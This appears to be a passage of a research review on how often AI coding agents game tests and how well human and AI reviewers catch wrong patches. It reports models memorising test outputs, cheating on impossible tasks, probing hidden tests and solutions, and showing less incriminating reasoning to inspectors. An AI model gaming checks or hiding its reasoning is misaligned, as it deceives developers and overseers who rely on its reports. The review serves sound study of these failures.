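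### Features that work alone and fail together

Most software, unlike a competition problem, doesn't fit in one file. Zhao and colleagues built *SpecBench* from 30 larger jobs, whose reference solutions run from about 1,500 lines for a parser to 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests mostly try one feature at a time, and the held-out tests use several together. For a database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups, while a held-out test does all three in a single query. The gap is again the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

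| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" that memorised the tests | 97% | 0% | 97 | Deliberate exploit |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features that don't share information |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Acceptance of invalid programs |

The memorised "compiler", written by Codex, recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results instead of translating source code into a form that a computer can run. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the fake. A developer who asks several agents for a patch and keeps whichever passes the most tests risks making the same choice.

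In the database, the agent had written separate code for each feature. After a join, the grouping code could not find columns from the other table, so the combined query failed. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate gaming. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 35% figure is rough.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures in the generated programs by cause and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Missed edge cases and features that failed in combination were much more common, and weaker models had more of the combination failures. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so those results didn't show which programs worked.

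The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Adding combined tests to the visible set did not reliably narrow the gaps. It cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

The supervised compiler best shows why the gap is a poor measure of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and nobody had optimised it for *SpecBench*. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The 900-program suite that guided its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues describe the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking, but an incomplete set of tests explains it without any exploit.

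### Figures for current models

The latest evidence comes from model developers and outside evaluators and is harder to compare. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting faults in the evaluation and using strategies the task prohibits as cheating. Some of Sol's attempts, for example, were meant to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

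METR gives no percentage, but its results show how much the cheating affected its estimate of the model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
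| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. METR also says that prompts and task wording can change the rate of cheating. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the note, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks".

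OpenAI reports much better results for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the AI publication Transformer, Astra scored 0.0% on a test designed to tempt it into cheating on hard problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Those flags cover more than test gaming, and Astra's rate can't be calculated because the number of flags for Sol is not stated.

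A score of zero is also compatible with occasional cheating. If a model cheats in none of n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% interval for its true rate is roughly 3/n. A model with 300 clean trials could therefore still cheat up to about once in a hundred. OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also warns that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Inspectors who rely on that reasoning may therefore miss more of Astra's cheating.

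Anthropic gives its models impossible coding tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. Both *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, and the technology site All Things How report how often the models cheat.

| Model | Cheating by default | With an instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
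| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 was no more honest than Opus 4.6 by default, but it responded far better to the instruction. The percentages may come from only 40 attempts, since they are all multiples of 2.5. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts. Such figures can also be wrong when first published. In September, Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its May report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

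Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties" in its summary. This is a general judgement, so it can't be compared with the rates in the table.

### Why these rates don't describe daily work

GPT-5 gamed the tests on 54% of the impossible tasks it attempted. Among passing patches the share is always 100%, because a patch can pass an impossible task only by gaming the tests. Maintainers would like to know what share of the passing patches in an ordinary queue are gamed, and neither figure measures that.

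*EvilGenie* comes closer to measuring how often passing code is wrong, because it records which programs passed. On the unambiguous problems, its tables imply that about 276 of the 435 submissions passed the visible tests. Two of these (0.7%) gamed the tests and were wrong. Another six were partial solutions that happened to pass the visible tests, which brings the share of wrong programs to 2.9%. But the agents were from 2025 and wrote single-file solutions to competition problems, so the result may not apply to longer tasks or newer models.

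The mix of tasks can change a rate several times over without any change in the agent. Let d be the share of tasks with defective tests, g₁ the gaming rate on those tasks and g₀ the rate on sound ones. The overall rate is

G = d·g₁ + (1 − d)·g₀.

In *EvilGenie*, the hardcoding rate is about 33% on defective tasks (g₁) and about 0.9% on the rest (g₀). At those rates, the overall hardcoding rate is 17% if half the tasks are defective, 2.5% if one in twenty is, and 1.2% if one in a hundred is.

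None of these experiments measured d in ordinary projects, where few tasks leave an agent with no honest way to finish. When a test conflicts with the instructions, as happens when the test is out of date, the agent can honestly update the test, which *ImpossibleBench* forbids, or ask the developer what to do.

Researchers also count hacking in different units. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games. For their main comparison, they counted a series of three games as one case of hacking if the model used a shortcut in any of them. A model with an independent 10% chance of cheating in each game would cheat in 27% of such series. In practice, a model that had cheated once nearly always did so again, so the chances were not independent.

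A model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden file containing the solution, but exploited a planted bug in 28% of series. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56% of series and exploited the bug in 32%. The rates also can't be simply adjusted for task difficulty. Most models cheated more as the games became harder, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy repair tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones.

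Gaming could be more common in daily work than in these tests, because developers may give looser instructions than the strict ones in *ImpossibleBench*, and a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than usual. However, some gamed patches never reach a reviewer. CI stops some, and the developer who ran the agent may discard others before opening a PR, which may be one reason why merged agent PRs delete tests less often than human ones. A rate per attempt includes the patches removed before review.

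## Whether reviewers notice subtly wrong code

A gamed or mistaken patch that passes CI does a project little harm if the reviewer spots the fault quickly. Researchers measure how often reviewers spot such faults by showing them code already known to be right or wrong and counting the mistaken verdicts. Most of the recent experiments test AI reviewers, and the best-known one with human reviewers used students.

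### How training made wrong programs more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a small coding model's programs before and after reinforcement learning. The tasks were hard algorithm problems with about 34 tests each. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The team imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

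Ten engineering and computer science students then judged programs from both versions of the model. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version had written it. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs written before the training and 47.9% of those written after it. Across all programs, their approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, although the model solved no more problems than before.

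The students checked the later programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the later model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. The later programs fooled more people even though they were less polished, so this result doesn't support the idea that polish hides faults.

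The reward during training came from tests rather than human approval, but the model still learned to write wrong programs that people accepted, because weak tests and hurried evaluators check the same simple cases. When the team trained a model against the full set of tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often. Better tests during training could therefore make the remaining errors easier for reviewers to find.

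The experiment is old and used a small model on short, self-contained puzzles. It had only ten evaluators, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It shows that this kind of training can make errors harder to notice, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss a current agent's errors.

### Professional reviewers and first-year students

Controlled experiments in which professional reviewers check AI agents' patches already known to be right or wrong are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The nearest is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which developers reviewed code with planted faults. Developers who started from a review by ChatGPT found no more of the planted faults than those who worked without it, and hardly any that it had not already listed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe what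 appears to be the same experiment. They add that the AI's review led developers to a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and that it saved no time.

This experiment tested AI help with reviewing, not the review of AI-written code, and today's AI reviewers find far more problems than the AI it used. The effect on the developers may still matter, because a person who reads an AI's review first may not look for many other problems.

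A much larger classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), examined how 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland responded to faults in AI-written code over 2,636 sessions. Each student described a task in words, a model wrote the program, and the platform ran hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the platform had the model add a small, realistic bug before the student received it.

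Students edited the code directly more often when the bug was planted, and their next attempt succeeded more often. With natural bugs, they more often rewrote the prompt, for example by adding a constraint or an unusual case. Repairs are part of the work of checking code, and a slip in otherwise correct code seems easier to repair than code that solves the wrong problem.

The study provides little evidence about whether reviewers notice faults, because the course had warned students that the model would make mistakes and the platform showed them a failing test. A reviewer with a passing CI run has no such help. First-year students also lack a maintainer's knowledge of the project and of what its users expect. The students in Wen and colleagues' study are more comparable to reviewers, since they had to decide for themselves whether a program worked. But a maintainer usually faces a longer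 change and a vaguer description, so the students' error rates don't carry over to code review.

### Engineers who looked for gaming

Reviewers who suspect gaming also have to agree on what it looks like. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write logs of imaginary coding sessions, some with gaming and some without. Three software engineers who use coding agents every day then labelled the logs and accepted about 81% of them. The resulting collection, TRACE, has 517 logs, 268 of which contain gaming.

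The team measured agreement between the engineers with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.776 for whether a log contained gaming and 0.82 for the type. If half the logs contained gaming, people who guessed would agree on 50% of them, and a kappa of 0.776 would mean agreement on about 89%. Two engineers would then disagree about roughly one log in nine, even though they were looking for gaming and could read the whole session.

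The engineers rejected more of the logs about "runtime manipulation", such as misuse of the command line, and "complexity gaming", which means shaping code to get past a complexity threshold. Deshpande and colleagues consider these categories more subjective. An agent's intention can be hard to judge. In one log, an agent changes a time limit instead of making the program faster, which a developer might also do for a good reason.

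The three engineers' agreement doesn't prove they were right, because all three could have missed the same trick. They also had more information than a reviewer who sees only the diff. AI models did poorly on the same logs. The best one, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one log at a time and 63% when given several to compare, on a measure that penalises both missed gaming and false accusations. Models often classified a log as free of gaming because the user in it had accepted the agent's work.

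### AI reviewers on patches that pass the tests

Duma and colleagues report that, in popular repositories, agents were the only reviewers of 58.8% of the agent PRs that had a recorded review. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

They took 90 agent-written patches for Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Using Yu and colleagues' stronger tests and some corrections of their own, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code, run commands and write tests, but could not use the web or see the official fix.

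| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
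| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches for about 41 cents each, while raising it from medium to high caught one more for $2.30. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 of the 90 patches without using any thinking. Shen and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are exploratory.

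Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered, so they may have decided that the defect was outside the scope of the issue.

The reviewers may have been right to accept some of these patches. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. It judged that the issue did for only six of the 55 wrong patches and did not for 32. Opus at medium effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. The 45% may therefore overstate how much the reviewers missed, though six patches are too few to give a reliable rate and no person checked the model's judgements.

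A maintainer who looks only at the verdict misses defects that the reviewer describes in patches it accepts. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and described the defect in 12 of those it accepted, so its reviews gave a maintainer reason to look again at 41. To catch those 12, the maintainer would have to read the comments on every accepted patch, including the correct ones, and decide which defects matter.

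The patches also address old, public issues, and Opus could reproduce much of the official fixes from memory, but this didn't seem to help. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review drew on a remembered fix, and 46% when it didn't. A model may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers, but the issues where Opus drew on memory may also have been harder to review.

The study had no outside funding, and Shen paid for the experiments. Shen also develops Trust My Bot, software for running agents that puts every change through an AI review. Zhang belongs to the same project, and Wang declares no competing interests. Shen and Zhang have a reason to want AI review to look worthwhile, which makes the high error rates they report more credible. However, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper and did much of the work of classifying its own reviews.

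### Merge rates after AI-only review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) presents a comparison that seems to measure how well AI reviewers do in live projects. It covers pull requests from the AIDev dataset that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes.

| Who commented | PRs | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
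|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers can't replace people. That may be true, but nobody checked whether the merged PRs were correct or the closed ones wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy. A better reviewer could have a lower merge rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 PRs, 30 of them wrong. If one rejects only the 30 wrong PRs and the other approves everything, the first merges 70 and the second merges 100.

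The two groups of PRs may also have differed from the start. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a PR they want, and an abandoned PR may have only a bot's comments because no person took an interest in it. The larger share still open fits this explanation. Also, some of the automated reviewers were not AI reviewers in the usual sense. GitHub's security scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 closed bot-only PRs.

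Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that unhelpful comments contributed to the closures. In 60% of the closed bot-only PRs, fewer than a third of the comments raised a problem the researchers considered important. But they did not measure this for merged PRs, so the comments there may have been just as unhelpful.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses half of the wrong patches, a team might add another. The benefit depends on whether the second reviewer catches the patches that the first one missed. If W is the number of wrong patches, m the share that the first reviewer misses, and c the share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses, then

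extra wrong patches caught = W × m × (1 − c).

If the two reviewers' misses are independent, c equals the second reviewer's usual miss rate. If both tend to miss the same patches, c is higher and the second reviewer catches fewer of the faulty patches that the first one missed.

Suppose 20 of 100 passing patches are wrong, and the first reviewer rejects ten of these and no correct ones. A second reviewer then spends 15 minutes on each of the remaining 90, or 22.5 hours in all. If the second reviewer catches five of the ten remaining wrong patches, each catch takes 4.5 hours of review. If they catch only two, each catch takes more than 11 hours. The review time per patch is an assumption, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

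The two miss rates in this example are close to what Shen and colleagues measured for two AI reviewers. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 13 in common, but they had 21. Haiku missed 51% of all the wrong patches but 81% of those Opus missed. Running the same model again may help even less than adding a second model, since Opus did not change its verdict on any of the 20 patches it reviewed twice.

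Those two models come from the same company. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which four AI reviewers from three model families checked five functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the function required. In an earlier test, Claude alone reviewed one function five times. Each time it questioned how the data were sorted, missed that the interpolation method was wrong, and declared the function correct. Adding another reviewer who lacks the same specialist knowledge is unlikely to help.

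Human and AI reviewers seem to overlap less in the bugs they catch. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging, and in the other half, someone found it afterwards. Counting only its first five comments, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

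The AI missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those they had missed. These rates would have been equal if the AI's misses had been independent of people's, so some bugs are hard for both. Together, people and the AI caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with about 86% if their misses had been independent. The human catch rate in this comparison is artificial, because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The collection also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so the true overlap may be greater.

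In the same study, AI reviewers did better on bugs visible in the diff than on those that required knowledge of other files or of the project. Their performance fell by as much as 25.5% on two private codebases at one large company, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff. People were relatively better at finding code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were relatively better at finding severe bugs. Some AI reviewers also trusted misleading PR descriptions, a mistake that a maintainer who knows the code may be less likely to make.

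A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Shen and colleagues paid far less, 9.5 cents per review, for Opus 5.5 at medium effort, but the two studies used different models, settings and code. Neither price includes the time people spend on the results, such as deciding which of the roughly six comments in each Opus 5 review are right. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31,073 reviews by the tool CodeRabbit, in which developers rejected 56.3%, mainly because they were false alarms, redundant, out of scope or at odds with what the developer intended.

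Another AI can't yet reliably tell correct review comments from incorrect ones. Pan and colleagues gave models a mixture of both. Most of the incorrect comments were altered versions of real ones. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, accepted nearly all the correct comments but recognised only 21% of the incorrect ones. A model that the team trained for the task recognised 38%.

False alarms can easily cost more than the AI reviews. Suppose a team receives 1,000 passing patches and one in six is wrong, roughly the share that Shen and colleagues calculate for Django. At the rates in their experiment, Opus at medium effort would stop about 88 wrong patches and reject 48 correct ones, while Haiku at high effort would stop 82 and reject 95. Choosing Haiku would save about $87 in model fees but send developers about 48 more false alarms. The saving is less than $2 per extra false alarm, enough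 for about two minutes of a developer's time at $50 an hour. The estimate is very rough because it rests on two false alarms for Opus and four for Haiku.

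## How much of the checking cost comes from gaming

A limited search found no study that measures how much of the checking cost comes from test gaming. The nearest evidence, such as Zhao and colleagues' finding that deliberate exploits were rare, gives gaming's share of faults rather than its share of checking time. The share of time therefore has to be estimated by calculation, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

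### Share of faults and share of time

Gaming can account for a much larger share of reviewers' time than of the faults they find. Reviewers who suspect gaming have to look for it in every patch, including those that contain none.

Suppose people check N patches that have passed their tests. The extra cost, in minutes, is

extra cost = N(s + g) + E·e + G·h.

Checking for ordinary faults adds s minutes per patch, and checking for gaming adds g minutes. Of the N patches, E have ordinary faults and take e minutes each to repair. Another G are faulty and gamed their tests, and these take h minutes each to repair. Gaming therefore accounts for N·g + G·h minutes of the total.

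The values below are illustrative, except that e is METR's rough estimate for repairing a test-passing patch.

| Work | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for ordinary faults | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Checking for gaming | 100 × 3 | 300 |
| Repairing ordinary faults | 25 × 26 | 650 |
| Repairing gamed patches | 2 × 40 | 80 |
| Total | | 2,030 |

Only two of the 27 faulty patches (7%) gamed their tests, but gaming accounted for 380 of the 2,030 minutes (19%). Most of that time went into checking patches for gaming, and 80 minutes went into repairs.

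The actual saving might be slightly less than 380 minutes, because an agent that stops gaming a task won't necessarily solve it. If both gamed patches became ordinary faults, repairing them would still take 52 minutes, and the saving would fall to 328 minutes. But the agent can often solve the task without gaming it. In *The Verification Horizon*, clean passes rose by 20 percentage points after the developers penalised shortcuts, though some of those passes may still have been wrong.

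### How the assumptions change the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other values as they were.

| Assumption | Total minutes | Minutes due to gaming | Gaming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2,030 | 380 | 19% |
| General checks already catch gaming (g = 0) | 1,730 | 80 | 5% |
| Checking for gaming takes one minute (g = 1) | 1,830 | 180 | 10% |
| No patch is gamed, but reviewers still check (G = 0) | 1,950 | 300 | 15% |
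| A broader definition moves ten faults from E to G | 2,170 | 780 | 36% |
| The same ten faults still take 26 minutes each | 2,030 | 640 | 32% |

The result is most sensitive to g. One more minute of checking per patch adds as much time as two and a half more gamed patches.

Gaming's share of the cost also depends heavily on how gaming is defined. The 36% figure exaggerates the effect because it is based on the assumption that reclassifying these ten faults adds 14 minutes to each repair. If the repair times stay the same, the total doesn't change and gaming's share is 32%.

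Figures in *The Verification Horizon* show that a real definition of gaming could change how even more cases are classified. About 60% of all training attempts passed, compared with 47% of those that tampered with the tests' expected results and 52% of those that overfitted to visible tests. Given how common each behaviour was, these rates imply that about 3 in every 100 passing attempts involved tampering and about 26 involved overfitting. These figures can't be used as estimates of G in everyday work, because they describe attempts during training and some of the patches may have been correct.

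Researchers can also overstate G by counting prohibited acts. For example, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* describes runs in which an agent edited a test file but also wrote a correct program. The time a reviewer spends on such an edit belongs mostly in g.

### Why honest patches also take longer to check

Even if every patch in the queue is honest, the reviewer doesn't know that before looking. The check for gaming is worth doing when

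p·k·L > g,

where p is the chance that a patch is gamed, k is the chance that this check catches a gamed patch that the rest of the review would miss, and L is the time the team would lose if the patch were merged.

Suppose the check takes three minutes per patch and catches every gamed one. If two patches in a hundred are gamed, the check saves time overall when missing one would waste more than 150 minutes. If only one in a thousand is gamed, missing it would have to waste more than 50 hours. A team that handles payments might still do the check at that rate, while the owner of a hobby project probably wouldn't.

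Reviewers also need evidence that the rate of gaming is low. Even 300 clean trials can't rule out a rate of one in a hundred. At that rate, a three-minute check is worthwhile if a missed patch would take more than five hours to deal with. A model that games less therefore reduces repairs immediately, but reviewers can cut back on checking only when they have reason to trust it.

Some of the time reviewers spend on suspicious patches would be necessary even without any risk of gaming. If a reviewer would have tried inputs that the tests leave out anyway, that time belongs in s. Only work that would disappear along with the risk belongs in g, such as checking that the agent hasn't quietly made CI skip a test. Gaming's share would be 10% if g were the one minute that GitHub's review timetable sets aside for changes to test settings and CI, but reviewers need to check some of those changes for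 other reasons.

Teams can lower g by automating some of the work, for example with a CI rule that blocks changes to existing tests until a person approves them. Reviewers can also check some patches more closely than others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 agent PRs and found that 28.3% were merged instantly, while a smaller group took much of the maintainers' attention. Its model predicts which PRs will need a lot of effort from features such as file types and patch size. The fifth of PRs it selected included 69% of the high-effort ones.

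If reviewers spent the three minutes only on the riskiest 20 patches in the example, gaming's share would fall from 19% to about 8%. This assumes they can tell which patches are risky. A model that predicts effort won't necessarily predict gaming, and a small patch containing a short special case could be among those merged instantly.

### Replacing the assumptions with measurements

Researchers have measured some of the inputs, though seldom for the same people or patches.

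| Input | Nearest measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| s + g | About 11 minutes per task in METR's first trial | Developers were checking AI output they had requested, and the figure includes cleaning it up |
| E + G | 18.6 wrong patches per 100 that passed, by Shen and colleagues' count | Some of the stronger tests may demand more than the issue did |
| G | 0.7 gamed and wrong programs per 100 that passed in *EvilGenie* | Short, clearly stated competition problems |
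| e | 26 minutes, according to METR | Rough estimates for four patches |
| s and g separately | None found | |
| h | None found | |

Shen and colleagues obtained their figure from 14,446 patches by 39 agents, of which stronger tests rejected 2,682. The figure is close to the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues reported for the 30 leading agents, as expected, since both studies use the same stronger tests. Those tests may be too strict, so the figure is better treated as an upper estimate of functional faults.

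If we use these figures and still assume that h is 40 minutes, the total for 100 patches is about 1,590 minutes. Gaming accounts for about 2% of that total if none of the 11 minutes of checking per patch is due to gaming, 8% if one minute is, and 21% if three minutes are. The range is therefore almost as wide with the available measurements as it was with the invented values.

The figures for E and e also cover different kinds of fault. The 18.6 wrong patches are mostly functional faults, but the four patches behind the 26 minutes needed more tests, documentation or tidying, and only one behaved wrongly. That repair time fits a wider count that includes patches that suit the project poorly. Maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected about 45 in every 100 passing patches, after adjustment for inconsistent reviewers. Counting poor fit increases the total without adding any gaming, and with 45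 ordinary faults, gaming's share rises from about 1% to 14% as g goes from zero to three minutes.

The 11 minutes may also be wrong for a maintainer who receives a finished PR. At the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, AI-written PRs took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. Shen and colleagues cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per PR rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. For a review that would otherwise take 15 minutes, those increases would add 3 and 14 minutes. The 20% includes waiting time, and larger PRs may explain part of the 91%. Neither comparison separates suspicion of gaming from other reasons for the delay.

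N is easier to count, but it should include only the patches that people check. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the rate of review by people other than the author fell below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors whose work is highly automated. Patches that nobody reviews add nothing to the checking cost, even if they cause damage later. E and G also include only the faults that reviewers find, so a team that reviews carelessly could appear to have a low checking cost.

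Researchers could measure g directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same honest patches and telling one group, truthfully, that an independent inspection of the agent's logs had found no gaming. If the groups were otherwise alike, researchers could use the difference in average review time to estimate how much time the suspicion of gaming adds. To measure h, they would need gamed and honestly mistaken patches for the same issues, and people to repair both.

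### Gaming as a minor part of ordinary unreliability

Most counts of faults suggest that gaming is a small part of the problem. In *EvilGenie*, held-out tests rejected nine passing programs, only two of which were outright hacks. Yu and colleagues found mostly logic errors and incomplete fixes. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out results, which suggests that many failures came from limited ability.

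Faulty patches that pass their tests are older than today's coding agents. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), Smith and colleagues called them "overfitting patches" in research on automatic program repair, and Qi and colleagues introduced the term "plausible patches" for patches that pass every test, whether or not they are correct. Faulty patches can pass without any deliberate cheating, because a program that tries many edits and keeps the first one that passes will sometimes keep a wrong one.

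Some of this evidence may understate gaming, because agents often can see the tests that judge their code in ordinary work, but agents such as those in Yu and colleagues' study could not. Still, merged agent PRs delete and edit existing tests less often than human ones, so there is no sign that this crudest kind of tampering commonly survives review. Code that special-cases the tests is harder to count, and Tang and colleagues' categories don't separate it from other faulty code.

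In the cost model's original example, all the work unrelated to gaming takes 1,650 minutes, so gaming would have to take just as long to account for half the total. With two gamed patches, reviewers would have to spend almost 16 minutes per patch looking for gaming, compared with 10 minutes for ordinary faults. If they spent only three minutes per patch, about 34 of every 100 patches that passed would have to be gamed. Nothing in the evidence on everyday work suggests either figure.

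Gaming, narrowly defined, is probably a minor source of faults and is unlikely to account for most of the checking time. Still, a problem that causes 7% of faults and takes up 19% of the checking time would be worth reducing, especially if a few changes to CI could do it.

### Training on tests as a cause of ordinary faults

Incomplete training tests also reward code with honest mistakes, so a model may learn to handle only the main case without trying to exploit a test. On this view, weak training tests produce most subtly wrong patches, and the distinction between gaming and honest error matters less than it seems.

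Testing this claim requires comparing models that differ only in how strong their training tests were. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes such an experiment. Its developers began with 5,351 test sets that shortcuts could pass, and strengthened 4,909 of them. The official fix still had to pass the stronger tests, and each new check had to follow from the issue or from the program's established behaviour. They then compared training on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with the stronger ones.

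With the weaker tests, the model appeared to master more of its training tasks but did less well on other tasks. Since only the tests differed, it must not have mastered some of the training tasks it appeared to. This is good evidence that weak tests make training worse. It doesn't show how many of the patches a reviewer sees are wrong for this reason, because the model trained with weaker tests could do worse on new tasks by writing patches that visibly fail their tests.

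Other results, including Wen and colleagues' experiment with student evaluators, also suggest that training has an effect. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. This large increase is in deliberate exploits, so it is weak evidence about unintentional faults.

Wrong patches can also pass without any further training. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tested revising patches against automatically written tests and did no training. Wu and colleagues also give the experiment's totals.

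Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 64 wrong patches that passed those tests, 50 (78%) were written before the model revised anything in response to the tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 71 (82%). Most of the wrong patches were first attempts that missed something the tests also missed, so adjusting a patch until it passed was not the main source of wrong patches in this experiment. Training may still have played a part, because the companies that developed these models may have trained them on tests beforehand.

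Claude's patches that passed only after revision were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 22% for those that passed at first. The revised patches may also have involved harder issues. Hiding the test code and the extra information about the failure didn't solve the problem, since eight of the 14 patches that newly passed were wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues instead let Claude revise its code against the project's own acceptance tests, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed them (5.8%) broke existing behaviour. That figure can't reveal faults that the acceptance tests miss.

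Repeated attempts can widen the gap between test results and real success even if the model never changes. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The agents could see how fast each program ran in isolation, while the researchers also timed it as part of a complete workload. After ten rounds, the share of programs that succeeded in isolation was 26 percentage points higher than the share that succeeded in the complete workload. After a hundred rounds, the gap was 58 points. Some of what looks like an effect of training may therefore come from letting an agent try again until it gets a good score.

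To decide whether training causes most subtly wrong patches, researchers would need to count them after training on weak and on strong tests. If w₁ is the number per hundred passing patches after training on weak tests, and w₂ the number after training on strong ones, then the share due to weak tests is

(w₁ − w₂) / w₁.

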